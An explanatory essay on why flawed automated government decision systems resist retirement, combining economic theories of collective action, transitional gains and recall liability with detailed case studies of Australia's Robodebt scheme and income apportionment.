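# Why flawed automated decision systems are hard to retire once people profit from their flaws

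## What it means to retire a system, and why a profitable flaw resists repair

Governments and companies use software to decide who owes a debt, whose claim looks fraudulent, how much an insurer receives, or who must answer for missing money. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a payment, or produces a result that staff treat as the decision. The definition includes the second case because many operators keep a person in the process on paper, but if a clerk signs whatever figure the screen shows, the software has made the decision. Examples include Robodebt, an Australian debt scheme built on promised savings, and MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which generated penalty income.

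A flaw is a fault in the rule, the data or the software that makes decisions wrong, unlawful or open to gaming. The operator is the agency or company that runs the system and answers for its decisions. Operators fix many flaws as routine maintenance. A flaw is harder to fix when it brings money, or something else of value, to people who have a say in whether the system continues.

### Suspension, unwinding and replacement

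Decommissioning a system involves three separate jobs that the word "scrapping" doesn't distinguish: suspension, unwinding and replacement. Suspension stops the system from making new decisions, temporarily or permanently, but leaves past decisions in place. Unwinding means finding and reviewing those past decisions, reversing the wrong ones and refunding the money. In replacement, the operator retires the software, contract or payment rule itself and something else takes over the work, sometimes an earlier version or the process the system had displaced.

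An organisation can suspend a system without unwinding or replacing it, because each task has different requirements. A minister or chief executive can suspend it with one instruction. To unwind it, staff must locate old files, settle which decisions were wrong, trace people who have moved or died, and find the money. Replacing it depends on contracts, procurement, and whether anyone still knows how to do the work another way.

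Suppose a benefits agency switches off a debt calculator in 2030. It spends three years in court over whether the old debts were lawful, starts refunds in 2033, and stays on the vendor's platform until the contract runs out in 2036. A newspaper could truthfully report in 2030 that the agency had stopped the system, though nothing would have changed for a person who had already paid a false debt. Another agency may install new software without cancelling any of the old debts. How long a system took to end therefore depends on whether "end" means stopping the calculations, refunding the debts, or replacing the software.

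### Who gains from a flaw

A treasury gains from the system when its budget includes booked savings, which are sums counted before the system has produced them. Ending the system then leaves a gap that taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere must fill. Refunds widen the gap, so a treasury has more reason to resist unwinding than to resist a pause.

The agency that operates the system may keep the penalties or meet its targets with fewer staff, and it may no longer employ the people who did the work by hand. The vendor earns fees while its contract runs, and replacing the system threatens those fees. Refunds cost the vendor little unless the contract makes it pay part of them.

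Outside exploiters are firms or individuals who have learned which inputs produce a favourable payment. The operator loses money to them, but they can defend the faulty rule through lobbying or litigation. Finally, users may like what a faulty product does for them, and they can resist a repair by complaining or taking their business elsewhere.

### Why the gainers so often prevail

The people who lose from a flaw usually outnumber those who gain, but their numbers may not be enough to win the argument. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He restates it in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), with the example of a tariff that raises the price of a crop. Every farmer who grows the crop gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing towards the lobbying. Since one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether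 the tariff passes, each farmer does best to let the others pay.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. A member who acts alone for the common interest keeps a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Two large firms can bargain over who does what, but a large group needs what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A union, for example, may have the power to make membership a condition of the job. Olson notes that the unemployed share a common interest but have nowhere organised to pursue it. The same problem can arise with software that decides benefits, where a vendor with one large contract may face thousands of claimants who each lost a modest sum and have never met. Courts can help the claimants, because a lawyer who expects a share of a joint award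 has a reason to organise them, which no single claimant has.

Olson's account explains who will fight, but it is less useful for explaining why people keep fighting for a privilege that no longer makes them rich. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) addresses this case. When a government creates a privilege, the first holders collect the gain. The price of getting the privilege then rises to reflect its value, so later holders do no better than they would in any other business, but they would still lose heavily if the scheme ended.

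Taxi permits are the usual example. New York permits, known as medallions, reached $1.2 million, according to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*, and most owners had bought theirs, so their profits went on paying off the purchase. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, doubts that gradual abolition would work, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin gave new licences to existing operators to sell to newcomers, which in Kay's view eased the problem without removing it. Buying the holders out is also difficult. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that they have no reason to believe a promise of compensation, since they lose their hold over the government once they surrender the privilege. Munger also quotes Tullock's later remark that changing government structures to shrink the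 profits people make from them "will be extremely hard, regardless of whether the profits are legal or not."

The trap does not require an asset that can be sold, such as a medallion. Tullock's *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986) applies the idea to a state university. Its first graduates profit from a scarce degree. As more students enrol, the advantage over going straight to work disappears, yet closing the university would still hurt its current students. A treasury's booked savings seem to work in much the same way, though this extension is not Tullock's. Once a government has spent the forecast savings on a tax cut or another programme, it has no surplus left to show for the system, and it faces a deficit if the system stops.

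A system can also become hard to leave when nobody profits from it. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative becomes harder. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the red share rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds fifty of each colour, a red draw raises the share only to about 50.5 percent, so chance draws early on affect the final mix far more than later ones.

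Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them are easy to find in a government computer system. Start-up costs are high, staff learn how to use the system, and other offices connect their own software to it, which makes it more useful to keep. People also plan on its survival, which helps it survive. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that such avoidable mistakes should be rare, because investors will back a better option even if it pays off late. Pierson grants that this has some force in markets but finds the corrective much weaker in politics, where rival agencies do not drive a bad one out of business, and where the cost of switching falls now while the benefit comes under a later government. He allows that a state can sometimes force a switch, as Britain did with the metric system, where the main problem was getting everyone to move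 at once and the cost of moving was fairly low.

Pierson's argument competes with any explanation based on profit. If exit costs alone cause the delay, systems whose flaws benefit no one should be just as hard to retire.

### A model of the decision to stop

An operator that knows of a flaw faces the same choice every month. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Stopping pays only if:

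**future liability avoided > income lost + cost of replacement + extra liability that stopping creates**

When an operator retires a flawed system, it in effect admits that the system's past decisions were wrong, and people who had accepted those decisions may then bring claims.

The legal scholar Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, a preliminary draft, works out the same problem for a manufacturer that privately learns its product may be dangerous. Let V be the revenue from further sales, H the harm if the product is defective, and q the chance that it is. Let π be the chance that an injured buyer makes a successful claim if there is no recall, and α the ratio of past sales to future ones. After a recall, Ben-Shahar assumes, every injured past buyer sues and wins. Carrying on is then worth V − πq(1+α)H to the manufacturer, and a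 recall is worth −αqH. Rearranged, a recall pays when

πqH > V + α(1−π)qH.

The left side is the future liability avoided. The right side is the income lost plus the extra liability on past sales, and it has no term for replacement. In Ben-Shahar's model, society would want the recall whenever πqH exceeds V, so the extra liability on past sales measures the distortion. That liability grows with α, so a worthwhile recall becomes harder the longer the product has been on sale.

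If π equals 1, the last term is zero. The manufacturer must then pay its past victims whether or not it stops, so the debt doesn't affect that decision. Therefore, only the part of the past liability that would otherwise go unclaimed deters the manufacturer from stopping, however large the total.

Ben-Shahar's most striking example is Baycol, a cholesterol drug. Its maker, Bayer, faced no lawsuits before it recalled the drug in 2001 and close to 15,000 within a year. The figures fit the model but do not isolate the effect of the recall, because Bayer acted once the danger had become clear, and some of those patients would presumably have sued anyway. Other theoretical work points in a similar direction for different reasons. Hua, in *Product Recall and Liability*, finds that under some liability rules a firm recalls less often than is socially optimal, and Spier finds that a manufacturer's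 own incentive to buy back a risky product is too weak. All of these models concern firms selling goods, and a public agency may behave differently.

Suppose an agency's software raises 1,000 false debts a month and collects $1,000 on each. The agency compares stopping today with running the system for one more year. Half of the people it wrongly charges will eventually win a claim, each costing the agency $4,000 in refunds, interest, damages and legal fees. If the agency admitted its error, that share would rise to three quarters. Replacing the software would cost $5 million.

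Running the system for another year would bring in $12 million and create $24 million of liability. If it stopped, an extra quarter of the people with false debts would claim, at $4,000 each, so every false debt already on the books adds $1,000 to the cost of stopping.

| | Month 3 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|
| False debts already raised | 3,000 | 36,000 |
| Future liability avoided | $24m | $24m |
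| Income lost | $12m | $12m |
| Cost of replacement | $5m | $5m |
| Extra liability from admitting error | $3m | $36m |
| Net result of stopping | $4m gain | $29m loss |

The software is no better at month 36 than at month 3, and each further month of use does the same damage. The only change is that more past decisions have accumulated. With these numbers, stopping and continuing cost the agency the same at month 7, and after that stopping costs more.

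The agency can stop more cheaply by announcing a pause for "technical review", admitting nothing and leaving the old debts alone. If nobody takes the pause as a confession, the last term drops out and stopping at month 36 yields a gain of $7 million. This would explain why suspension can come years before unwinding. An operator in this position has a financial reason to end the new decisions quietly and defend the old ones for as long as it can. A law that declares the past decisions valid would have the same effect on the sum.

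The risk of outside exposure, by contrast, makes stopping openly more attractive. Suppose the agency thinks a court or an auditor may reveal the flaw during the coming year, which would raise the share of successful claims to three quarters for old and new debts alike. Staying silent then protects the agency only if the flaw is never revealed. At month 36, with the other figures unchanged, stopping openly becomes the better choice once the agency puts the chance of exposure above about 60 percent.

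Pierson's point about short horizons also affects this calculation. A minister who expects half of all claims to fall due after the next election may count only half of them. At month 3, that minister weighs $12 million of avoided liability against $18.5 million in lost income, replacement and new claims, and keeps the system running even though stopping is cheapest then.

The same incentives discourage an operator from investigating. Ben-Shahar shows that a manufacturer inclined to keep selling will spend too little to find out whether its product is dangerous, because it would be slow to act on bad news. An agency might put off an audit for the same reason, in which case its ignorance at month 36 would be partly its own choice.

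American evidence law has a partial remedy. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect. The committee that drafted it said the stronger reason for the rule was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. But a court may still admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. A rule of evidence also cannot stop a withdrawal from alerting people that they have a claim, and Ben-Shahar's result depends on that effect.

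The model leaves out conscience. Officials sometimes stop a harmful practice because they think it wrong, and staff sometimes tell a journalist or refuse to carry it out. The model also treats breaking the law as just another financial cost, although an agency without legal authority for its decisions has a duty to stop however much money it would lose, and a court can order it to. The model omits reputation too. An operator may stop early to keep the public's trust, or deny the flaw because its leaders have vouched for the system.

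The calculation also assumes that one operator has a single budget. In government, the treasury may receive the income while the agency pays for the new software and a later administration pays the claims, so an official can face very different costs and benefits from those in the table.

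## Robodebt: an Australian debt scheme built on promised savings

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its central flaw was income averaging, which spreads a person's pay evenly over a period regardless of what they earned each fortnight. Government lawyers warned against this method in 2014. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028 for compensation.

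Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, paid benefits and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services handled the law and policy behind those benefits. Two inquiries later examined what their officials and ministers did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, covered the whole scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covered only six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation.

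### How income averaging worked

Australian law ties a person's benefit to income in each fortnight. Recipients told Human Services what they had earned fortnight by fortnight, while employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Royal Commission's account of how Robodebt combined the two records:

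1. The software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared.
2. Where the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the gap or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights under review.
4. Where the averaged amount exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated that fortnight's benefit as overpaid.
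5. The department demanded the money back, sometimes with a 10 percent penalty.

A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in total, and lawfully claim benefit in the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. She truthfully declared no income for the 13 fortnights on benefit, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500.

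Suppose a simplified income test lets recipients earn A$100 a fortnight before losing any benefit, then takes away 50 cents for each further dollar. Although she owes nothing, the software would find an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all, and the penalty would bring the demand to A$2,860.

The software often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given. If her employer had correctly recorded a six-month job, the software would have calculated A$1,000 for each fortnight she worked and found no debt. But the recorded dates might not match the time a person had actually worked. Averaging also gives the right answer for someone on a constant wage, and officials had used it that way before Robodebt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they did so rarely, and usually with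 the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable.

Under Robodebt, the department automatically averaged a recipient's income if the recipient did not respond. Compliance officers had previously checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for information when they needed it. The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and recipients had to disprove the department's figure, sometimes with records of work from five years earlier.

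### From legal advice to budget measure

The compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to check more cases, first proposed averaging in June 2014 and cited a section of the Social Security Act as its authority. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the branch had misunderstood the section, which permits a form of averaging only in specified circumstances.

Social Services officials disliked the proposal when they heard of it in October. Their lawyers then advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services knew before launch that the method was unreliable. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, though this figure doesn't measure how large the errors were.

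Officials could have asked parliament to change the law. Instead, after Social Services repeated its objections in January 2015, Human Services removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief to Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. The final version, dated 12 February, still contained advice that the proposal needed legislation, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. It also included estimated savings of roughly A$1 billion. Morrison signed it on 20 February and authorised the departments to develop the plan.

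The cabinet committee that approves spending considered the resulting submission on 25 March 2015. The submission also no longer included the warning about legislation. It did not explicitly mention averaging, and it promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it, and the savings went into the 2015–16 budget.

In a pilot of the scheme in May and June 2015, Human Services wrote to about 2,600 people. Some 60 percent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The Royal Commission concluded that, at full scale, about 60 percent of cases would therefore end in debts that were probably wrong. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official, but a manager told them it would not go to her.

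By this stage the budget depended on the scheme's savings. The government extended the scheme to two more financial years in its mid-year budget update of 2015, and to another three in the update of December 2016. According to the Attorney-General's Department, savings from the 2016 package contributed significantly to the governing coalition's plan to balance the budget.

### What the scheme promised and what it cost

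The Royal Commission's figures cover the financial years 2014–15 to 2021–22. The Attorney-General's Department reports that the government accepted the net cost as correct.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772.0 |
| Savings delivered | 406.2 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971.4 |
| Net cost | 565.2 |

The scheme delivered about 8.5 percent of the savings that governments had booked. Part of the shortfall came from treating every discrepancy as a likely debt, although two records can differ without any overpayment. Officials also ignored earlier checks by compliance staff, which had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money for those years. The online system worked badly too, and the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

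The scheme may have saved money in some years, because the net cost includes the expense of closing it and related legal costs. The net cost also excludes the second compensation settlement, which came later and would raise it to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.75 billion of debts that the government cancelled. If the figure is that sum, most of it is money that the government either never collected or had no right to keep.

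### The pause of 2017

By the end of 2016, recipients, journalists and welfare groups were complaining loudly about false debts. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 while it fixed problems that had appeared during the rollout.

The Royal Commission describes a narrower suspension. According to the Attorney-General's Department, from February to August 2017 the department running Robodebt stopped applying averaged tax data to people who had received an initial letter but had not started or finished their review. These people were especially likely to have their tax data averaged, because the software did this whenever someone failed to answer. The suspension left existing debts in place and did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

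Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, changed the process. His department renamed the scheme and required a staff member to take a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge wanted the system to work better, but also found that he wanted to repair its public image and avoid scrutiny of its basic features. He believed that the cabinet decision bound him to continue the scheme.

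On 6 January, while Campbell was away, her stand-in, Jackson, asked for legal advice on averaging. Human Services had never obtained any. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because she feared the advice might reach the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against government and who had just opened an inquiry.

Social Services did have legal advice from 2014, but its representatives did not mention it when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. Two days later, the department asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a fresh opinion. This time she wrote that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission judged that this advice was wrong and that she gave it because a colleague had pressured her.

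On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to hold back the older one, according to the Royal Commission. The plan failed because Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to new legislation. The Ombudsman's office asked again, and on 1 March Social Services sent both opinions but wrongly said that Human Services had changed the scheme in response to the earlier concerns.

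The Ombudsman saw the 2014 advice before reporting, but it came with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Social Services also withheld the instructions its lawyers had received in 2014, which would have shown that their advice concerned essentially the same scheme. Finn Pratt, the department's secretary, added a letter stating that the scheme met legal requirements, without checking whether it did.

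The National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises the Ombudsman's April 2017 report as finding that the scheme complied with law and policy. The Royal Commission, however, found that the Ombudsman had relied heavily on Pratt's letter, and that ministers and officials later overstated what the report supported. After the report, the scheme's defenders could cite an independent review, and Human Services resumed full averaging in August.

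The consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had been reviewing the scheme over the same months. Campbell contacted the firm on 31 January 2017, and by early June it had almost finished a critical report. Human Services never received the report but paid the rest of the fee. The Royal Commission inferred that Campbell had stopped it because its detail would damage the department and herself. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission later demanded records of any instruction to stop the report, PwC produced eight documents, none of which mentioned such an instruction.

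The restarted scheme relied heavily on averaging, which staff used in roughly 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations each year between 2017–18 and 2019–20, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The share of initial letters that led to a debt fell from about 80 percent in the second half of 2016 to about 52 percent under the revised process. Tudge's changes may have spared some people, but they left the unlawful calculation in use for more than two further years.

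### How the scheme ended

Recipients could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. On 8 March 2017, while the Ombudsman was still investigating, the tribunal decided that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. Each loss at the tribunal affected only one debt, but an appeal could have produced a ruling that affected the whole scheme.

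Doubts about legality returned in 2018. Tribunal member Terry Carney criticised the scheme in a decision and then in a published article. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell at Human Services, asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino assured her that it was. In August, Social Services, where Campbell was now secretary, obtained a draft opinion from the law firm Clayton Utz. The Attorney-General's Department reports that officials paid for the opinion but never had it finalised, and that the minister did not receive it.

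The courts posed a greater threat to the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and Human Services recalculated her debt within days. Deanna Amato sued in June. The Royal Commission found that in both cases the department tried to avoid a judgment on income averaging.

In March Leon told the Ombudsman that the scheme's legal position was "not uncertain" and persuaded him to drop a section on legality from a second report. Late that month government lawyers advised in draft that Masterton was likely to win and that the department should consult a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. Leon did not correct her statement after receiving the draft advice, and officials took about five months to brief the Solicitor-General.

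The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September 2019 and confirmed that averaging did not comply with social security law. Leon did not tell the minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October, and Social Services received a copy on 7 November. Another barrister had meanwhile advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim.

Robert ordered an end to the practice on 8 November. Leon testified that she urged him to apologise and admit the error, and that he answered "we will double down". The Royal Commission thought he had probably used the phrase, and took him to mean that the government would look for other ways to recover debts and did not intend to admit a mistake.

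He announced on 19 November that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. The scheme closed altogether on 30 June 2020.

### Refunds and two settlements

The government began unwinding Robodebt in 2020, when it cancelled debts worth A$1.751 billion and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It did not try to make the debts lawful retrospectively, although parliament later took that approach with another faulty calculation, income apportionment.

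Refunds did not compensate people for the time they had gone without the money, or for the distress. Lawyers had filed a class action, a claim on behalf of everyone affected, on the day of Robert's announcement. According to Shorten, in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the government's lawyers resisted until the day the trial was due to start. They settled that day, in November 2020. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* reports that 54 percent of recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter less than A$50.

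When they first settled, the claimants lacked proof of what officials had known. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that he saw little evidence they had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published that kind of evidence, including the attempts to mislead the Ombudsman. The claimants' lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and The New Daily reports that the new evidence was the reason for reopening the case.

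In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* describes the agreement as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people have registered claims.

Under a proposed split set out in a notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025), the firm that financed the litigation would receive A$71.25 million, or 15 percent of the compensation. That would leave A$403.55 million for the claimants, an average of about A$3,200 for each person registered.

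According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects to start paying the last group, people who chose an individual assessment, in mid-2028, more than eight years after the suspension.

The difference between the two settlements also shows what concealment was worth to the government. The second payment is more than four times the first, though the harm predated both agreements. Some of the increase may reflect the political will of a new government that had campaigned for an inquiry. But the claimants' case was also weaker while the evidence stayed hidden, as in Ben-Shahar's model of product recalls.

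### Where the two inquiries disagree

The Royal Commission put its referrals in a sealed chapter. The government has since released it, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported. The anti-corruption agency at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. The investigation began in April 2025, took evidence from 39 witnesses at private hearings and reported in March 2026.

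| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the cabinet submission would mislead | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
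| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice, then overstated the department's case | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading cabinet; blocked legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Allowed cabinet to be misled; may have known or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

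The inquiries agree most closely about Wilson. They differ over whom Withnell deceived. The Royal Commission concluded that he set out to mislead cabinet, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he told two Social Services officials the scheme would not use averaging when he knew it would. On the Anti-Corruption Commission's account, Social Services dropped its objection in 2015 because Human Services had lied to it. The Royal Commission was less forgiving and thought Wilson had avoided asking how the scheme could work without averaging.

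The disagreement over Morrison is about what a minister may take on trust. In February he signed a brief stating that the plan needed legislation, and in March he put forward a submission indicating that it did not. The Royal Commission held that he had a duty to ask what had changed. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice.

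The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it unlikely that Morrison had noticed the inconsistency. The submission was one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio, and he relied on his departments and on a finance briefing. The Royal Commission had also found that he wanted to avoid new legislation. He denied saying so, and every official from the two departments who testified in the later investigation confirmed that he had not said it to them.

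The agency added that an experienced minister who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because he would expect it to be exposed soon. That argument is weaker than the testimony, since the scheme lasted more than four years after cabinet approved it.

The agency also applied a different test. It had to be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a person's conduct met a legal definition of corruption. That definition covers breaches of public trust and conduct that undermines the honest performance of official duties. The agency agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of the departments but held that serious maladministration often falls outside the definition. It cited Justice Murphy's remark that, between a blunder and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the blunder.

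Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. Both have retired, and key admissions they made during the investigation cannot be used in a criminal court. The agency judged the remaining evidence too weak to refer to prosecutors.

### Savings, legal exposure and the length of the delay

The savings are a much better explanation than fear of past liability for why officials left averaging out of the cabinet submission. A change in the law would have needed parliament's consent, and the Royal Commission concluded that the government could not achieve the savings without averaging. Human Services had seldom used the method, so it had few old debts to defend.

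The National Anti-Corruption Commission puts more weight on incompetence. It blames the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable and pressure from a senior official to deliver the program within the original cost estimates. These explanations are compatible, because the budget set both the deadline and the estimates.

The promised savings explain less of what officials did from 2017 onwards. Officials could see by then that the scheme would never produce the promised money, yet they tried harder to avoid a clear legal answer. The Royal Commission inferred that Musolino gave no written warning in 2017 because executives feared the professional consequences of having run an unlawful scheme. By 2018 she would also have had to explain her earlier silence. The anti-corruption findings leave that account of her motives in dispute. If it is right, honesty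 became a greater risk to individual officials' careers as time passed, whereas the treasury would pay the refunds.

The government kept the scheme going through nearly three years of public criticism. In late 2019, it gave up averaging within eight weeks of receiving the Solicitor-General's opinion, even though the budget still counted on savings from the scheme. This suggests that the booked savings were not enough to sustain the scheme after an authoritative statement that it was unlawful, and that it had lasted because the government avoided such a statement. The evidence is imperfect, because Amato's case was close to exposing the problem anyway and the real savings had turned out to be small.

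On this evidence, the promised savings explain the launch and most of the first 18 months. Reluctance to learn or admit that the debts were unlawful probably explains more of the 34 months between the pause of January 2017 and the end of averaging than the savings do. No one can measure exactly how much each contributed. Tudge wanted to protect both a cabinet decision and his own reputation, and Robert was still looking for other ways to raise debts after he had accepted the legal advice. A government with no savings at stake would also have found it easier to ask its lawyers whether the debts were lawful.

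The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made recommendations to address both problems. It wanted departments to attach legal advice to budget proposals and to document the assumptions behind promised savings. It also recommended a legal duty on the heads of departments to help the Ombudsman. Finally, it proposed requiring Social Services to finalise a draft legal opinion within three months or record why it had not, so that officials could no longer leave an unwelcome opinion in draft, as they did with Clayton Utz's. By February 2026, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had implemented the first three measures and most of the recommendations on legal practice.

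## Income apportionment: when a parliament made past errors lawful

Besides Robodebt's income averaging, Australia's welfare system used another unlawful calculation, called income apportionment. For about thirty years, Services Australia and its predecessors spread the pay on a payslip evenly over the days it covered, even when some of those days fell in a different benefit fortnight. The government refunded the debts that averaging had produced, but it dealt with apportionment through retrospective validation, a law that makes past unlawful decisions lawful so that nobody has to reverse them.

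### How the method worked

Until 7 December 2020, the law counted income in the benefit fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. Many payslips did not show which days the person had worked, and employers' pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, the government's 2025 analysis of what to do about the old debts, calls apportionment a practical answer to this problem. Staff divided the pay by the number of days in the pay period, then multiplied that daily figure by the number of those days in each benefit fortnight.

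Suppose a woman earns A$700 in a two-week pay period and does all the work in the first week. The first week falls at the end of one benefit fortnight, and the second falls at the start of the next. Apportionment spreads her pay evenly at A$50 a day, so A$350 counts in each fortnight. Under a simplified income test, as in the Robodebt example, she can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

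- If she claims benefit only from the later fortnight, she owes nothing, because she earned all the money beforehand. Apportionment puts A$350 into that fortnight and produces a false debt of A$125.
- If she claims in both fortnights, the law cuts her benefit by A$300 in the earlier one and by nothing in the later one. Apportionment cuts it by A$125 in each, so the error leaves her A$50 better off.

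The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament, gives a more realistic example in which a casual worker with three overlapping pay periods has a false overpayment of A$62.70 over two fortnights.

Robodebt used a year's pay from tax records and could assign income to a period months away from when it was earned. Apportionment relied on payslips, usually from the recipients themselves, and typically moved income into a neighbouring fortnight. Apportionment's errors were therefore smaller, but it probably affected many more people. The department counts 5.5 million debts that staff may have calculated this way, involving about 3 million people and worth A$4.4 billion.

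Lawyers had warned about averaging before Robodebt began. With apportionment, by contrast, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies had genuinely misunderstood the law, according to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025).

### What a sample of old debts showed

Services Australia examined 970 debts that involved employment income and found that 63 percent relied on apportionment. It had enough evidence to recalculate only about two thirds of those. According to the Parliamentary Library, 264 of the 410 recalculated debts shrank, by an average of A$194, and 119 grew, by an average of A$180. Another 12 did not change, and in 15 cases the government owed the person money.

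If all 5.5 million debts followed the same pattern, the overcharges would total roughly A$430 million and the undercharges about A$180 million. These are rough figures. The sample left out debts from before 2003, as well as family and child care payments. Only about 5 percent of the recalculations used records of the exact days when people earned their income. Most counted the money in the fortnight when the employer paid it, so the exercise mostly compared one approximation with another.

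Profit probably did not keep apportionment going, because the errors ran in both directions and nobody had measured them. The practice still lasted for decades, which fits Pierson's account of path dependence. But its persistence is weak evidence about resistance to repair, because officials did not know until late 2020 that the practice was flawed.

### From discovery to the pauses

The Ombudsman's investigations covered the use of apportionment from 2003 to December 2020, although the department has since traced it back to at least 1991. Apportionment ended almost by accident, when a law meant to simplify income reporting took effect on 7 December 2020. Under that law, income counted when the employer paid it, so staff no longer needed to work out when a person had earned it.

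Senators had questioned the method at a hearing that October. In early 2021 a tribunal rejected it in several cases and accepted it in others, and in March the agencies sought outside legal advice. By mid-2021 Services Australia had stopped raising or reviewing debts that might depend on apportionment. It did not pause collecting existing debts until 30 October 2023, so for more than two years people could be repaying a debt that the agency refused to review.

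The agencies did not inform the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, until February 2023. In his submission to the Senate, *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No.2) Bill 2025*, Anderson (2025) recalls that the agencies' early estimate was about 100,000 affected debts. His report of August 2023 found the method unlawful and criticised long delays in settling the legal advice. A second report, in December, found that the agencies still had no plan to put things right.

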